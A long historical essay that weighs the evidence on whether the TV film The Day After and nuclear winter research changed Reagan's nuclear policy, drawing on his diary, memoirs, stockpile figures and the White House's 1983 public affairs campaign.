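# Did The Day After and nuclear winter science change Reagan's and Gorbachev's decisions on nuclear weapons?

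## Nuclear weapons in the early 1980s and how to tell whether a leader was influenced

*The Day After* is an American television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. In the same year, scientists gave the name "nuclear winter" to the cooling of the Earth they expected if a nuclear war set cities on fire and filled the upper air with smoke. Both came to the attention of Ronald Reagan, President of the United States from 1981 to 1989, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991. So did other warnings, including a secret briefing on the American war plan, a Hollywood thriller about a computer, and the explosion of a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl.

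In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, and in 1991 they signed another that cut their long-range weapons. Some of the people involved later partly credited the film or the science. Judging that claim requires knowing what the situation was before either leader encountered them.

### The two arsenals

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives declassified totals of 23,208 American warheads in 1981, Reagan's first year in office, 23,305 in 1983 and 23,317 in 1986. The stockpile had peaked at 31,255 in 1967. During Reagan's eight years it varied by about 3 per cent, and it reached its highest level, 23,575, at the end of September 1987, ten weeks before he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The warhead count is therefore a poor measure of whether his policy changed,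 and negotiating offers, directives and deployments are better ones.

Soviet warhead totals are outsiders' estimates. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen reprinted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 32,049 Soviet warheads in 1981, 35,804 in 1983 and 45,000 in 1986. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, put the 1986 peak lower, at just over 40,700. The table gives totals to the single warhead up to 1985 and in round thousands from 1986, so part of its increase of nearly 6,000 between 1985 and 1986 may come from a change of method. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945–1996*, warned that even the American government had no agreed truth about Soviet forces, only estimates from agencies with different information and biases.

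Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that there are about 12,187 today.

Many of these weapons stood ready to fire. According to Norris and Cochran, the United States kept roughly two-thirds of its operational long-range forces on alert, including nearly all its land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union could fire more than 80 per cent of its land-based intercontinental missiles within minutes. Soviet bombers were not on alert, and only 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were at sea at any time. Military planners in Omaha, Nebraska, drew up the American plan for using the weapons, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). At one time they matched more than 10,000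 warheads with targets, allowing for timing, reliability and how well each target could withstand a blast.

The reasoning behind all this was deterrence, which means preventing an attack by keeping the power to retaliate with unacceptable damage. Enough weapons have to survive a first strike to do that, which is one reason for keeping so many and keeping them on alert. Deterrence also depends on both sides expecting a nuclear war to be ruinous. A horrifying account of such a war could therefore persuade a viewer either that the weapons must go or that they must stay because fear of them keeps the peace.

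### The quarrel over missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that could reach western Europe but not the mainland United States. NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 to agree on a response. In their communiqué, they complained of the missile's accuracy, mobility and range, and of a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, while the alliance had no land-based missiles of comparable range in Europe (NATO, 1979).

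The ministers worried about credibility. If the Soviet Union threatened European cities with SS-20s, the United States might be able to reply only with weapons based at home or at sea, and the Soviet Union would then strike back at American cities. If Moscow doubted that a president would accept that to defend Hamburg, deterrence in Europe would weaken.

The ministers decided that the United States would station 572 new missiles in western Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, to replace an older model, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. It would also withdraw 1,000 other warheads from Europe and offer the Soviet Union talks on equal, verifiable limits. Diplomats came to call the weapons at issue intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF.

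Moscow at first refused to negotiate on those terms, and talks did not open in Geneva until November 1981. That month Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this kind. Soviet negotiators would not give up missiles they had already deployed in exchange for ones that had not yet arrived. Large crowds marched against the NATO deployment in Bonn, London and other European capitals, but the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation left the talks.

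### The freeze movement

Many Americans supported the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, set out the idea in 1980, and the movement behind it was also called the nuclear freeze.

*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a study of how audiences received *The Day After*, traces the growth of the nuclear freeze movement to alarm at Reagan's first years in office. Reagan raised military spending and said that the Soviet Union was more capable of waging nuclear war. In a poll of late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. The Catholic bishops' conference, the United Presbyterians and the American Baptists backed a freeze that year. By 1982 polls showed support as high as eight in ten, and in June hundreds of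 thousands of people marched for a freeze in New York. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting one.

In the same polls, as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze as supported one. Reagan's officials also objected that a freeze would stop NATO from deploying any of its 572 missiles while leaving the SS-20s in place. The freeze movement was putting political pressure on Reagan well before he saw *The Day After*, and he was due to face the voters again in November 1984.

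### Leaders and events

Reagan was president for most of the 1980s, and his vice-president, George H. W. Bush, succeeded him in January 1989. The Soviet Union had four leaders that decade. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. Gorbachev then took power at 54 and held it until the Soviet state dissolved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
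| 20 January 1981 | Reagan takes office |
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan proposes the zero option |
| 12 June 1982 | Freeze march in New York |
| 8 March 1983 | Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme of research into defences against ballistic missiles |
| 3 June 1983 | *WarGames* opens in American cinemas |
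| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down Korean Air Lines flight 007 |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan records in his diary that he has watched *The Day After* |
| Autumn 1983 | Reagan attends a briefing on the SIOP |
| 31 October 1983 | Scientists present nuclear winter at a conference in Washington |
| November 1983 | NATO holds Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearses the release of nuclear weapons |
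| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators leave the INF talks |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a televised speech on relations with the Soviet Union |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs a directive on computer security |
| 11 March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| 15 January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2000 |
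| 26 April 1986 | Chernobyl reactor explodes |
| 11–12 October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet at Reykjavik |
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |
| 31 July 1991 | Bush and Gorbachev sign START, the treaty on long-range weapons |

### Vividness, credibility and salience

Vividness is how concrete, visual and emotionally striking an account of a danger is, whether or not it is accurate. Scientific credibility is how far scientists, and the officials who must act on a claim, accept it as sound. An account can easily have one without the other, but people often confuse the two because they tend to believe the accounts they remember best.

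Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense under Reagan, made a vivid claim with little credibility. As Overpeck recounts, Jones maintained that Americans could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors, plastic sheeting and earth: "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". He meant to reassure people, so the claim also shows that a vivid account need not be frightening. The advice had some basis, because earth does block much of the radiation from fallout, but a covered ditch would not protect people from the blast over a city, the fires, or the loss of hospitals and food supplies afterwards.

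The U.S. Department of Energy's annual totals of nuclear weapons are credible but not vivid. They are the government's own count, which is about as authoritative as such a number can be, but few readers would be frightened to see 23,305 listed for 1983.

Salience is how much of a decision-maker's attention an issue holds compared with other issues. A president may have believed for thirty years that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still spend his week on taxes and Lebanon. If a film then leads him to raise nuclear war at three meetings in a row, the issue's salience has risen even though his beliefs about it haven't changed. This is probably the most likely way for a film to influence someone who already receives intelligence briefings, and it is easy to miss if one looks only for changed beliefs.

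### Five questions for each case

Whether a film, a briefing or a calculation influenced a leader comes down to five questions.

1. Did the leader meet the material? A screening log, a diary entry or the minutes of a briefing can settle this. A copy in the building cannot, since aides watch and read a great deal on a president's behalf. Scientific papers in particular tend to reach a leader as an adviser's summary, which may be more certain or more doubtful than the paper was.

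2. Did he react at the time, in writing or before witnesses? A remark in a diary that evening counts for a good deal. Silence counts for less than one might think, because busy people leave most of what they feel unrecorded.

3. Did his position or policy then differ from before? This needs a baseline, and the missile quarrel shows why. The INF Treaty of 1987 came four years after *The Day After*, and it looks like a great change of heart in a president who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. Yet Reagan had proposed to abolish these missiles in November 1981, two years before he saw the film. Most of the movement between 1981 and 1987 was on the Soviet side.

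4. Does a document link the two? The best evidence would be minutes in which the leader gives the material as a reason for a decision, before or while he takes it. A mention in a later speech is weaker, since politicians also cite films and findings in support of what they have already decided to do.

5. What else could explain the change? In the autumn of 1983 the answer is: a great many things. The airliner, Reagan's viewing of the film, the nuclear winter conference, Able Archer and the broadcast all fall within twelve weeks. In October of that year Reagan also acquired a new national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, and an election was a year off. For Gorbachev the rival explanations include a stagnant economy and the cost of the Soviet armed forces.

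If a leader never encountered the material, it could have influenced him only indirectly, through advisers or voters who had. If he encountered it, reacted strongly and later changed course, but no document links the reaction to the change, influence is possible but unproven. Most claims of this kind are in that position. A missing document doesn't disprove influence, because leaders rarely write down why they changed their minds and may not know.

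### Diaries, memoirs and three kinds of change

Contemporary evidence, meaning diaries, memos, minutes and speeches made at the time, counts for more than memoirs and interviews given years later, chiefly because the people who produced it did not know how things would turn out. Reagan published his memoirs in 1990, after he had signed the INF Treaty and the Berlin Wall had fallen. Anyone looking back from that point will tend to see earlier events as leading to the treaty and to remember best the ones that fit. People also merge events that happened close together, which is a serious problem here because so much happened in the autumn of 1983. Retired statesmen, film-makers and scientists also have reputations to protect.

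Records from the time have flaws too. Reagan could expect others to read his diary one day, speechwriters drafted most of his public words, and note-takers at meetings leave things out. A memoir can be good evidence when it supplies a detail that can be checked, or when the author admits something that reflects badly on him. But if the diary from the time doesn't mention a point, a memoir alone is weak support for a claim that a film changed policy.

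A leader's mood, rhetoric or policy can change, and evidence that one changed does not prove that another did. A change of mood lasts hours or weeks, and the evidence for it is a diary or a witness. A change of rhetoric, meaning what the leader says in public, can matter a good deal because the other side listens, but a speech is easy to give and may be meant mainly for allies, Congress or voters. A change of policy alters what the government does, such as its instructions to negotiators, its budget, its directives, or the missiles it sends or withdraws. In January 1984 Reagan spoke of the Soviet Union in a much milder tone than he had used a year earlier, while Pershing II missiles went on arriving in West Germany and SDI research continued.

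Dread of nuclear war also does not lead to any single policy. By 1986, as Arkin, Burrows and colleagues noted at the time, both leaders had proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan wanted to do this by building defences that would make the missiles useless, while Gorbachev's three-stage plan depended on a ban on developing, testing or deploying those defences.

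## Reagan's view of nuclear war and his viewing of The Day After

Reagan wanted to be rid of nuclear weapons before he became president, so *The Day After* cannot have given him that wish. The film could still have made the wish more urgent or easier to act on. Whether it did depends on how far he had already gone, in words and in policy, by the time he watched it on the morning of 10 October 1983.

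### Reagan and nuclear weapons before October 1983

Stanford's Hoover Institution describes Reagan as a young pacifist who had given up pacifism by the Second World War but still abhorred war. The fullest study of his views on nuclear weapons is the historian Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005). Lettow recounts that in December 1945 Reagan, then a film actor, agreed to take part in an anti-nuclear rally in Hollywood but withdrew when his studio, Warner Brothers, objected. He argues that Reagan came to want the abolition of all nuclear weapons and meant it literally, and that most of his advisers thought the idea impractical and preferred not to publicize it.

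Lettow relies partly on interviews with former officials, who were looking back after some twenty years. But Reagan also spoke publicly about nuclear war long before *The Day After*. In August 1976, having just lost the Republican nomination to Gerald Ford, he told the party's convention in Kansas City about a letter he was writing for a time capsule. He said the great powers had aimed missiles at each other that could arrive in minutes and "destroy virtually the civilized world we live in".

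Reagan particularly disliked mutual assured destruction, the form of deterrence in which each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other. He agreed that the United States had to be able to retaliate, but he objected to having no other protection. In a 1988 memoir, his adviser Martin Anderson described visiting the North American air defence headquarters, inside a mountain in Colorado, with Reagan in July 1979. A general told them that the United States could track an incoming Soviet missile but could not stop it. By Anderson's account, it troubled Reagan that a president under attack could only strike back or do nothing. Anderson published this recollection nine years after the visit, but it fits what Reagan said as president.

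Reagan may also have watched a simulated nuclear war while he was president. Thomas Reed, who worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that Reagan attended an exercise called Ivy League in the White House Situation Room on 1 March 1982. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president. Red dots on a map of the United States marked where Soviet warheads were landing, and they covered the country in less than an hour. Reed wrote that Reagan was badly shaken. He published this account 22 years after the event, and without minutes or a diary entry from March 1982, his description of Reagan's feelings remains unconfirmed. If Reed's outline is right, Reagan saw the exercise 19 months before he watched a tape of *The Day After*.

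His radio address of 17 April 1982 is much firmer evidence, because its text is in his published presidential papers. Reagan told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them and said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He repeated that sentence for the rest of his presidency, and people often quote it as a product of his later change of heart.

Some evidence points the other way. In October 1981 Reagan told a group of newspaper editors that he could imagine the two sides using tactical nuclear weapons against troops in the field without escalating to all-out war. In May 1982 the *New York Times* reported on a Pentagon planning document that called for forces able to "prevail" in a long nuclear war. Given these reports and Jones's remarks about shovels, it was reasonable for outsiders to think that the president believed a nuclear war could be won.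 Reagan did not necessarily share the Pentagon planners' view, but he was responsible for their plans and did not stop them.

Reagan proposed deeper arms cuts than his reputation suggests. After the zero option of November 1981, he proposed at Eureka College in Illinois on 9 May 1982 that each side cut its long-range ballistic missile warheads by at least a third, to equal ceilings, and keep no more than half of the remainder on land. The limit on land-based warheads would have affected the Soviet Union more, because it had most of its warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had most of its own in submarines. Critics thought Reagan had made both offers expecting Moscow to refuse, and some officials who backed the zero option probably did expect that. Lettow thinks Reagan was sincere. The zero option later became the basis of a treaty.

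Reagan also went on buying weapons, because he thought that the Soviet Union would agree to cuts only if it faced an arms race it could not win. In *The Reagan Doctrine*, a doctoral thesis on the president's own part in Soviet policy, Ryan (2010) puts "Peace through Strength" first among five ideas that, in Ryan's view, guided that policy. According to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Reagan was quite willing to talk to the Soviets, provided that he conducted the talks himself. Negotiation was already official policy. NSDD 75, a directive of January 1983, set three aims towards the Soviet Union: to contain and reverse its expansion, encourage change inside it, and negotiate agreements with it.

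On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced SDI on television. He asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" and called on scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He added that defences could prepare the way for agreements to "eliminate the weapons themselves". Lettow treats this as the clearest expression of Reagan's wish for abolition. Frances FitzGerald's history of SDI, *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), gives more weight to politics, because the freeze movement was popular and the speech gave Reagan an answer to it. Both accounts can be true. Either way, Reagan had publicly proposed making nuclear weapons obsolete, and then eliminating them, before he saw *The Day After*, so he did not need the film to suggest the idea.

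### What the film shows and leaves out

Brandon Stoddard, who ran ABC's film division, had the idea for *The Day After* while Carter was president. According to Overpeck, it came to him after he saw *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. Stoddard wanted to show the lives of ordinary people after a nuclear war, not events in the president's bunker. Edward Hume wrote the script, and Nicholas Meyer, who had just made a successful *Star Trek* film, directed. In *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*, Meyer recalls that he was about the fourth director ABC approached and that he did not expect the network ever to broadcast the film.

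The film is set in and around Kansas City, Missouri, and Lawrence, a university town in Kansas, with missile silos in the farmland nearby. Russell Oakes is a surgeon, the Dahlbergs are farmers preparing for their daughter's wedding, and Billy McCoy is an airman at one of the silos. In the background, radio and television reports describe a crisis over Berlin that becomes a war in Europe and then a nuclear war. The characters watch American missiles rise from the fields and understand that Soviet missiles must be on their way. The destruction lasts about five minutes, and the rest of the film is about the survivors. Food and medicine run out, farmers learn they should scrape away their topsoil before planting again, soldiers shoot looters, and radiation slowly kills several of the main characters. At the end, the dying Oakes weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger holds him.

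Nobody in the film explains who started the war. The Pentagon had offered to help the production if the script blamed the Soviet Union, but the film-makers declined. The characters have no political opinions about nuclear weapons, and ABC removed a reference to the Pershing missiles in Europe. The film understates the attack. Radio operators report about 300 incoming missiles, although the Soviet Union had some 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles, and EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles than the film shows. A notice at the end warned viewers that the real effects would probably be worse. The survivors suffer from burns, radiation, hunger and violence, but not from a change in climate. Reagan watched the film before the scientists presented their nuclear winter findings in Washington, so he was not reacting to them.

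The film was therefore vivid and fairly credible, though with omissions. CONELRAD (2010), a website on Cold War popular culture, reports that Hume interviewed scientists and read Defense Department studies and civil defence pamphlets. The list of sources that ABC gave to the press, which Overpeck examined, leans towards disarmament: Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, Helen Caldicott's *Nuclear Madness* and material from Physicians for Social Responsibility. It also includes a standard government handbook on the effects of nuclear weapons and a 1979 study by Congress's technology office. A president could have had more exact versions of these facts whenever he asked. Hume and Meyer added a town, a wedding, and people whom viewers had got to know for an hour before the bombs fell.

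ABC called the film apolitical, but Meyer, its director, soon told journalists that the network was spending millions of dollars to "call Ronald Reagan a liar". Overpeck takes the lie to be officials' claims that a nuclear war would be easy to survive. Intondi (2024), in *The Power of Movies, Then and Now*, a review in an arms control journal, adds that Meyer hoped the film would help remove Reagan from office.

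### The diary entry of 10 October 1983

Reagan's handwritten diary includes a short passage on the film. His *Diary Entry* (1983), which is on his foundation's website, opens, "Columbus day. In the morning at Camp D. I ran the tape". "Camp D." is Camp David, the president's country retreat in Maryland.

A second record made at the time is consistent with this. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's official log of his movements, has no entries for that morning. The first entry is his helicopter flight back to Washington at 1.58 in the afternoon, which left enough time for a two-hour film. The log does list three other films he watched that weekend, including *Never Say Never Again*, a James Bond film in which criminals steal two nuclear warheads.

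Reagan then summarised the story: the film "has Lawrence Kansas wiped out in a nuclear war with Russia". The missiles actually destroy Kansas City, while Lawrence survives in a terrible state, with a working hospital that the injured reach on foot. Reagan seems to have remembered the film's general effect better than its plot.

Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was "powerfully done—all $7 mil. worth", and that ABC had not sold any of its 25 advertising spots "& I can see why". Both remarks reflect his experience of making films for a living. Between them is the often quoted line: "It's very effective & left me greatly depressed." There is no reason to doubt this, because he wrote it for himself on the day, about a film whose director disliked him, and had no political reason to exaggerate, but it describes only his mood.

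Reagan then wrote that he "cant say" whether the film would help the "anti nukes". He was thinking of the freeze movement and expected the film to matter in the argument with it.

Near the end of the entry, Reagan wrote that the government had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and "to see there is never a nuclear war". For Reagan in 1983, a deterrent meant the weapons he was already building, including the Pershing missiles due to arrive in West Germany a few weeks later. He had already expressed the wish that there should never be a nuclear war in his radio address of April 1982. He wrote nothing in the entry about talks with Moscow, cutting weapons, or having been wrong.

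Reagan is nevertheless often said to have written that the film changed his mind about nuclear war. Intondi attributes the phrase "deeply affected" to the diary, but it is not in the entry. In The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, A. B. Stoddard, whose father had the idea for the film, quotes the entry fairly, including the line about the deterrent, but introduces it as a record of how the film "profoundly affected him". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the film a "piercing wakeup shriek" for Reagan, then mentions a speech in which he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons, followed by the INF Treaty. The order of events is right, but readers have to infer the causal link.

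The official log also shows that Reagan was working on START, the talks on long-range weapons, in the week before he saw the film. On 3 October he discussed the talks with members of his commission on strategic forces and then with several members of Congress. On 4 October he gave final instructions to Edward Rowny, his negotiator, and announced new American proposals in the Rose Garden. The main one was a "build-down", under which each side would retire more warheads than it added. Senators Cohen, Nunn and Percy, all of whom he met on 3 October, had been pressing for it. Reagan announced the proposals before he saw the film, so seeing it cannot have influenced them.

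The log shows no obvious change in Reagan's routine after the viewing. On 11 October he received the Chinese foreign minister and went to a World Series game in Baltimore. On the 12th his national security briefing included two arms control specialists, but one of them, Ronald Lehman, had also attended on the 3rd. The log records names and times but not what anybody said, and the diary is selective, so he may have talked about the film without it appearing in either.

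Reagan mentioned the film in his diary again five weeks later, on 18 November, two days before the broadcast. He wrote that "We know it's 'anti-nuke' propaganda", and that the administration would present it as a reason why "we must keep on doing what we're doing". Gizmodo, a technology site, has published the passage. He wrote it during the White House campaign around the broadcast, so he may have been repeating his staff's plan. Even so, if he believed the film had overturned his policy, he would hardly have called it propaganda in his private diary and planned to use it to support that policy.

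### The memoir and the telegram

Reagan returned to the film in his memoir, *An American Life* (1990). He reproduced the diary entry with light edits, changing the conclusion to "we have to do all we can to have a deterrent". He then described the briefing on the war plan that he attended later that autumn, and wrote that its sequence of events resembled the film's in several ways. He added that some people at the Pentagon still claimed a nuclear war was "winnable", and that he thought they were crazy.

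The comparison of the film with the briefing in Reagan's memoir is good evidence that he still remembered the film seven years later and connected it with something more serious than television. It is weaker evidence of what he thought in 1983. Writers who quote the comparison often miss this distinction. Lauder's *Apocalypse Now — and Then*, a review of a book about the film, presents the comparison as part of a diary entry about the briefing, but it comes from the memoir.

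The memoir's passage about *The Day After* concerns the autumn of 1983 and doesn't mention the INF Treaty, although people often claim that the memoir also links the film directly to the treaty.

Meyer makes a stronger claim in *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*, an undated essay. He writes that Reagan came to power believing in a "winnable" nuclear war, and that after seeing the film Reagan flew to Iceland, met Gorbachev and signed the treaty on intermediate missiles. But Reagan had publicly rejected the idea of a winnable nuclear war 18 months before he saw the film. The Iceland meeting, in October 1986, ended without an agreement, and the two men signed the treaty in Washington 14 months later. Meyer was also in no position to know what Reagan was thinking.

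In a 2010 interview, Meyer said that a telegram Reagan supposedly sent him after a summit with Gorbachev was a myth, and that the sentiment came from a friend's letter to him. Articles about the film still quote the telegram: "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." A genuine telegram would have connected the film to an agreement in Reagan's own words, but it would have been a courtesy to a director after the event and would not have shown why Reagan did anything.

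### David Craig's case that the film helped end the Cold War

David Craig makes the most developed argument for the film's influence in *Apocalypse Television: How The Day After Helped End the Cold War* (2023). Craig, who teaches communication at the University of Southern California and used to produce television films, interviewed Stoddard for the book. He summarises the book in his article *The Day After* (2023), where he writes that the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

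Craig has made the claim that the film changed Reagan's mind with at least three degrees of strength. In an interview for USC Annenberg's *Meet the Author*, he recalls hearing "almost folkloric stories" that it did, and says he found that they were true. In his book, as Lauder quotes it, he is more careful: "No one would claim that The Day After singularly changed the President's mind." Elsewhere in the interview, he says Reagan had always been against nuclear weapons, and that the film and the public's response to it gave him "license – and cover" to pursue diplomacy.

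Reagan watched *The Day After* and wrote down his reaction the same day. According to Craig, he insisted on seeing it over his chief of staff's objections. The evidence on these points is better than for almost any other film a president has watched. A reversal in his positions is harder to find. The table compares them before and after he watched the film.

| Matter | Before 10 October 1983 | Afterwards |
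|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone could win a nuclear war | No, in his radio address of April 1982 | No, in almost the same words, to the Japanese parliament in November 1983 |
| Missiles in Europe | Zero option from November 1981, with deployment if talks failed | Deployment from November 1983; treaty on zero terms in 1987 |
| Long-range weapons | Cuts of a third proposed in May 1982; build-down announced on 4 October 1983 | Same proposals; Soviet negotiators suspended the talks in December 1983 |
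| Missile defence | SDI announced in March 1983 | Directive of January 1984 set up the research programme |
| Tone towards the Soviet Union | "Evil empire" in March 1983 | Much milder in January 1984 |

Only Reagan's tone clearly changed within a few months. That change matters, and his speech of January 1984 is the best place to look for an effect of the film, though by then he had also had the war-plan briefing and reports of Soviet alarm. The claim that his policy changed is harder to defend. Craig describes Reagan's first three years as a time of harsh rhetoric, abandoned agreements and SDI, but leaves out the zero option and the Eureka proposal, which makes the later treaties look like a turnaround. Craig also calls Reagan "actually a nuclear abolitionist" whose staff hid the fact, which is hard to reconcile with a reversal. If Reagan already wanted abolition, the change was in how openly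 he pursued it.

No document connects the film to a decision. The closest is the memoir's comparison of the film with the briefing, which mentions no decision. Craig's broader reason for taking the film seriously is that Reagan, in the book's words, was as likely to learn about foreign policy from a Hollywood feature as from his advisers. People find this plausible because Reagan had been an actor. An academic interviewed in The Open University's *The Day After 40 Years On* notes the same "tendency to think" that an ex-actor must have been especially open to the film. Reagan's acting career is a reason to look for an effect, but it isn't evidence of one, and it can lead people to accept thin evidence they would reject for a president who had been a lawyer.

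Lauder, a former CIA official and arms control negotiator, raises the other large difficulty, that the United States could not end the Cold War alone. Soviet television did not show the film until 1987, and he regards that broadcast as a symptom, not a cause, of the changes under way there. He also traces the INF Treaty to NATO's missile decision of 1979, which Craig's book barely discusses. He accepts that the film may have contributed to the change of tone, and that this may have made agreement easier. He also wishes Craig had asked about other viewers. George H. W. Bush helped plan the administration's response to the broadcast and signed START eight years later, but whether the film affected him is an open question.

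A rival explanation credits the protesters. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, concludes from interviews with Reagan-era officials that they did listen to critics of the arms race. He disputes Bush's 1992 claim that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had worked. In his account, the film added late to pressure that had been building since 1981. Intondi, who reviewed Craig's book favourably, also attributes Reagan's change of course to the film together with the freeze movement and the New York march of June 1982. He counts Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won among the results. Reagan made that statement two months before the march and 18 months before he saw the film, so at most the earlier stages of the movement could have prompted it.

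These objections weaken Craig's idea of "license – and cover" less than they weaken the claim that the film changed Reagan's mind. Craig's idea could hold even if Reagan already wanted to negotiate and learned nothing at Camp David. A hundred million frightened viewers could have made it easier for him to speak of peace without seeming weak to his own supporters. But that would require the broadcast to have moved the public towards negotiation, or at least the White House to have believed it had.

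## The broadcast of The Day After: the White House campaign and the effect on viewers

Two days before ABC showed the film on 20 November, the *Washington Post* reported that senior Reagan administration officials feared it "could heighten fears about Reagan's hand on the nuclear trigger", according to The Bulwark. By then, the White House had spent more than two weeks preparing its response.

### Kevin Hopkins's advice

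Kevin Hopkins, director of the White House Office of Policy Information, watched the film on 2 November and sent a memo the next day to Edwin Meese, counsellor to the president and one of Reagan's closest aides. Hopkins called the film "well-done and powerful" and expected it to have a significant effect on public opinion. He evidently did not know that Reagan had watched it at Camp David more than three weeks earlier, because he urged Meese and the president to watch it "if you have not already done so".

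Hopkins proposed that Reagan speak on national television for five minutes immediately before the film. This would reach nearly everyone about to watch, without drawing more people to the film as a speech earlier in the week might. Hopkins also enclosed an article that he wanted to publish under his own name in the *Wall Street Journal*. It listed five mistakes for other supporters of a strong defence to avoid.

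- Mocking the film's faults. Some of the early dialogue was bad, Hopkins thought, but the film had "impact" all the same.
- Criticising ABC for showing it. The timing was awkward, just before NATO deployed its Pershing II missiles, but he thought people were better off knowing what a nuclear war would be like.
- Complaining about political bias. He agreed that the film leaned left, but he expected viewers to forget about that after a few seconds of watching people turn to skeletons.
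- Denying that nuclear war was possible.
- Arguing about how bad it would be. Carl Sagan had just publicised the claim that even a small nuclear war could wreck the atmosphere. Hopkins called disputes over such findings "thumb-twiddling", because a full-scale war would end civilisation anyway.

Hopkins conceded the film's main point, that nuclear war was unwinnable, and wrote that conservatives should therefore stop arguing about that and talk about how to prevent one. A year or two earlier, Jones had told a reporter that people could survive a nuclear war if they had enough shovels to dig shelters.

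Hopkins sketched a different script to show that the same horrors could support deterrence. In it, Reagan announces a freeze the day after the broadcast and cancels the Pershing missiles. The Soviet Union, emboldened, closes off West Berlin and overruns West Germany. NATO uses a nuclear weapon to stop the invasion, and the two sides destroy each other. The sketch has a weakness that Hopkins did not mention. Only the United States freezes its weapons in it, whereas the freeze movement wanted both sides to do so.

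In the address Hopkins drafted for him, Reagan would have said that nuclear war had weighed on his mind every day since he took office. He would have described his offers in the START and INF talks, blamed the Soviet Union for rejecting them, and argued that a freeze would leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities and give Moscow no reason to accept cuts. He would have presented SDI as the long-term hope and promised to keep a strong deterrent in the meantime. He would also have called for the two sides to "reduce, and ultimately dismantle completely" their nuclear arsenals.

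None of this was new policy. Hopkins was clearly shaken by what he had watched, and in response he looked for a better way to defend what the administration was already doing.

Reagan did not give the address. The article probably appeared in a different newspaper. The Reagan Library's *Popular Media, 1980s* (2022), a guide to its files, lists a folder of *Washington Times* articles by Hopkins and by George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, dated 21 November.

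### The public affairs campaign

Senior officials, including Keyworth and the communications director, David Gergen, met on 4 November to discuss the film. *The Apocalypse will be Televised* (Underwood, 2011), a doctoral dissertation that draws on the White House files, describes the plan that followed. The plan's drafters guessed that 20 million people would watch and predicted that public opinion on the administration's nuclear policy "will be negative". They told officials to seem calm and sympathetic and not to over-react.

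The plan only partly followed Hopkins's advice. Its stated aim before the broadcast was to make people "question the propriety of the film", meaning to ask whether frightening entertainment about nuclear war was good for society. Hopkins had warned against this sort of criticism. But the plan also called for officials to say they hoped the film would lead more people to support Reagan's efforts to reduce nuclear weapons.

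The White House gave its spokesmen the same talking points, that deterrence had prevented a nuclear war for 38 years and that Reagan was negotiating with the Soviet Union in Geneva and Vienna. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, appeared on NBC's *Meet the Press*, and Richard Perle of the Pentagon appeared on several programmes. The Republican National Committee was ready to use these points, and a conservative group called Citizens for America sent packets of them to Congress.

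Gergen told the *New York Times*, "I am not saying we welcome the film". He called it powerful but complained that it left out the central question of how to prevent nuclear war. Conservatives outside the government were much harsher. The television preacher Jerry Falwell called the film a pre-emptive strike against deterrence and demanded airtime to reply. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

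Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, argues that the administration made an unprecedented effort to avoid publicly attacking the film or its producers, and that it worked with private conservative organisations to use the film to promote its own policies. That fits Gergen's careful tone, though the plan to question the film's propriety shows that officials were less restrained in private. They may have stayed polite in public partly because they left the criticism to these organisations.

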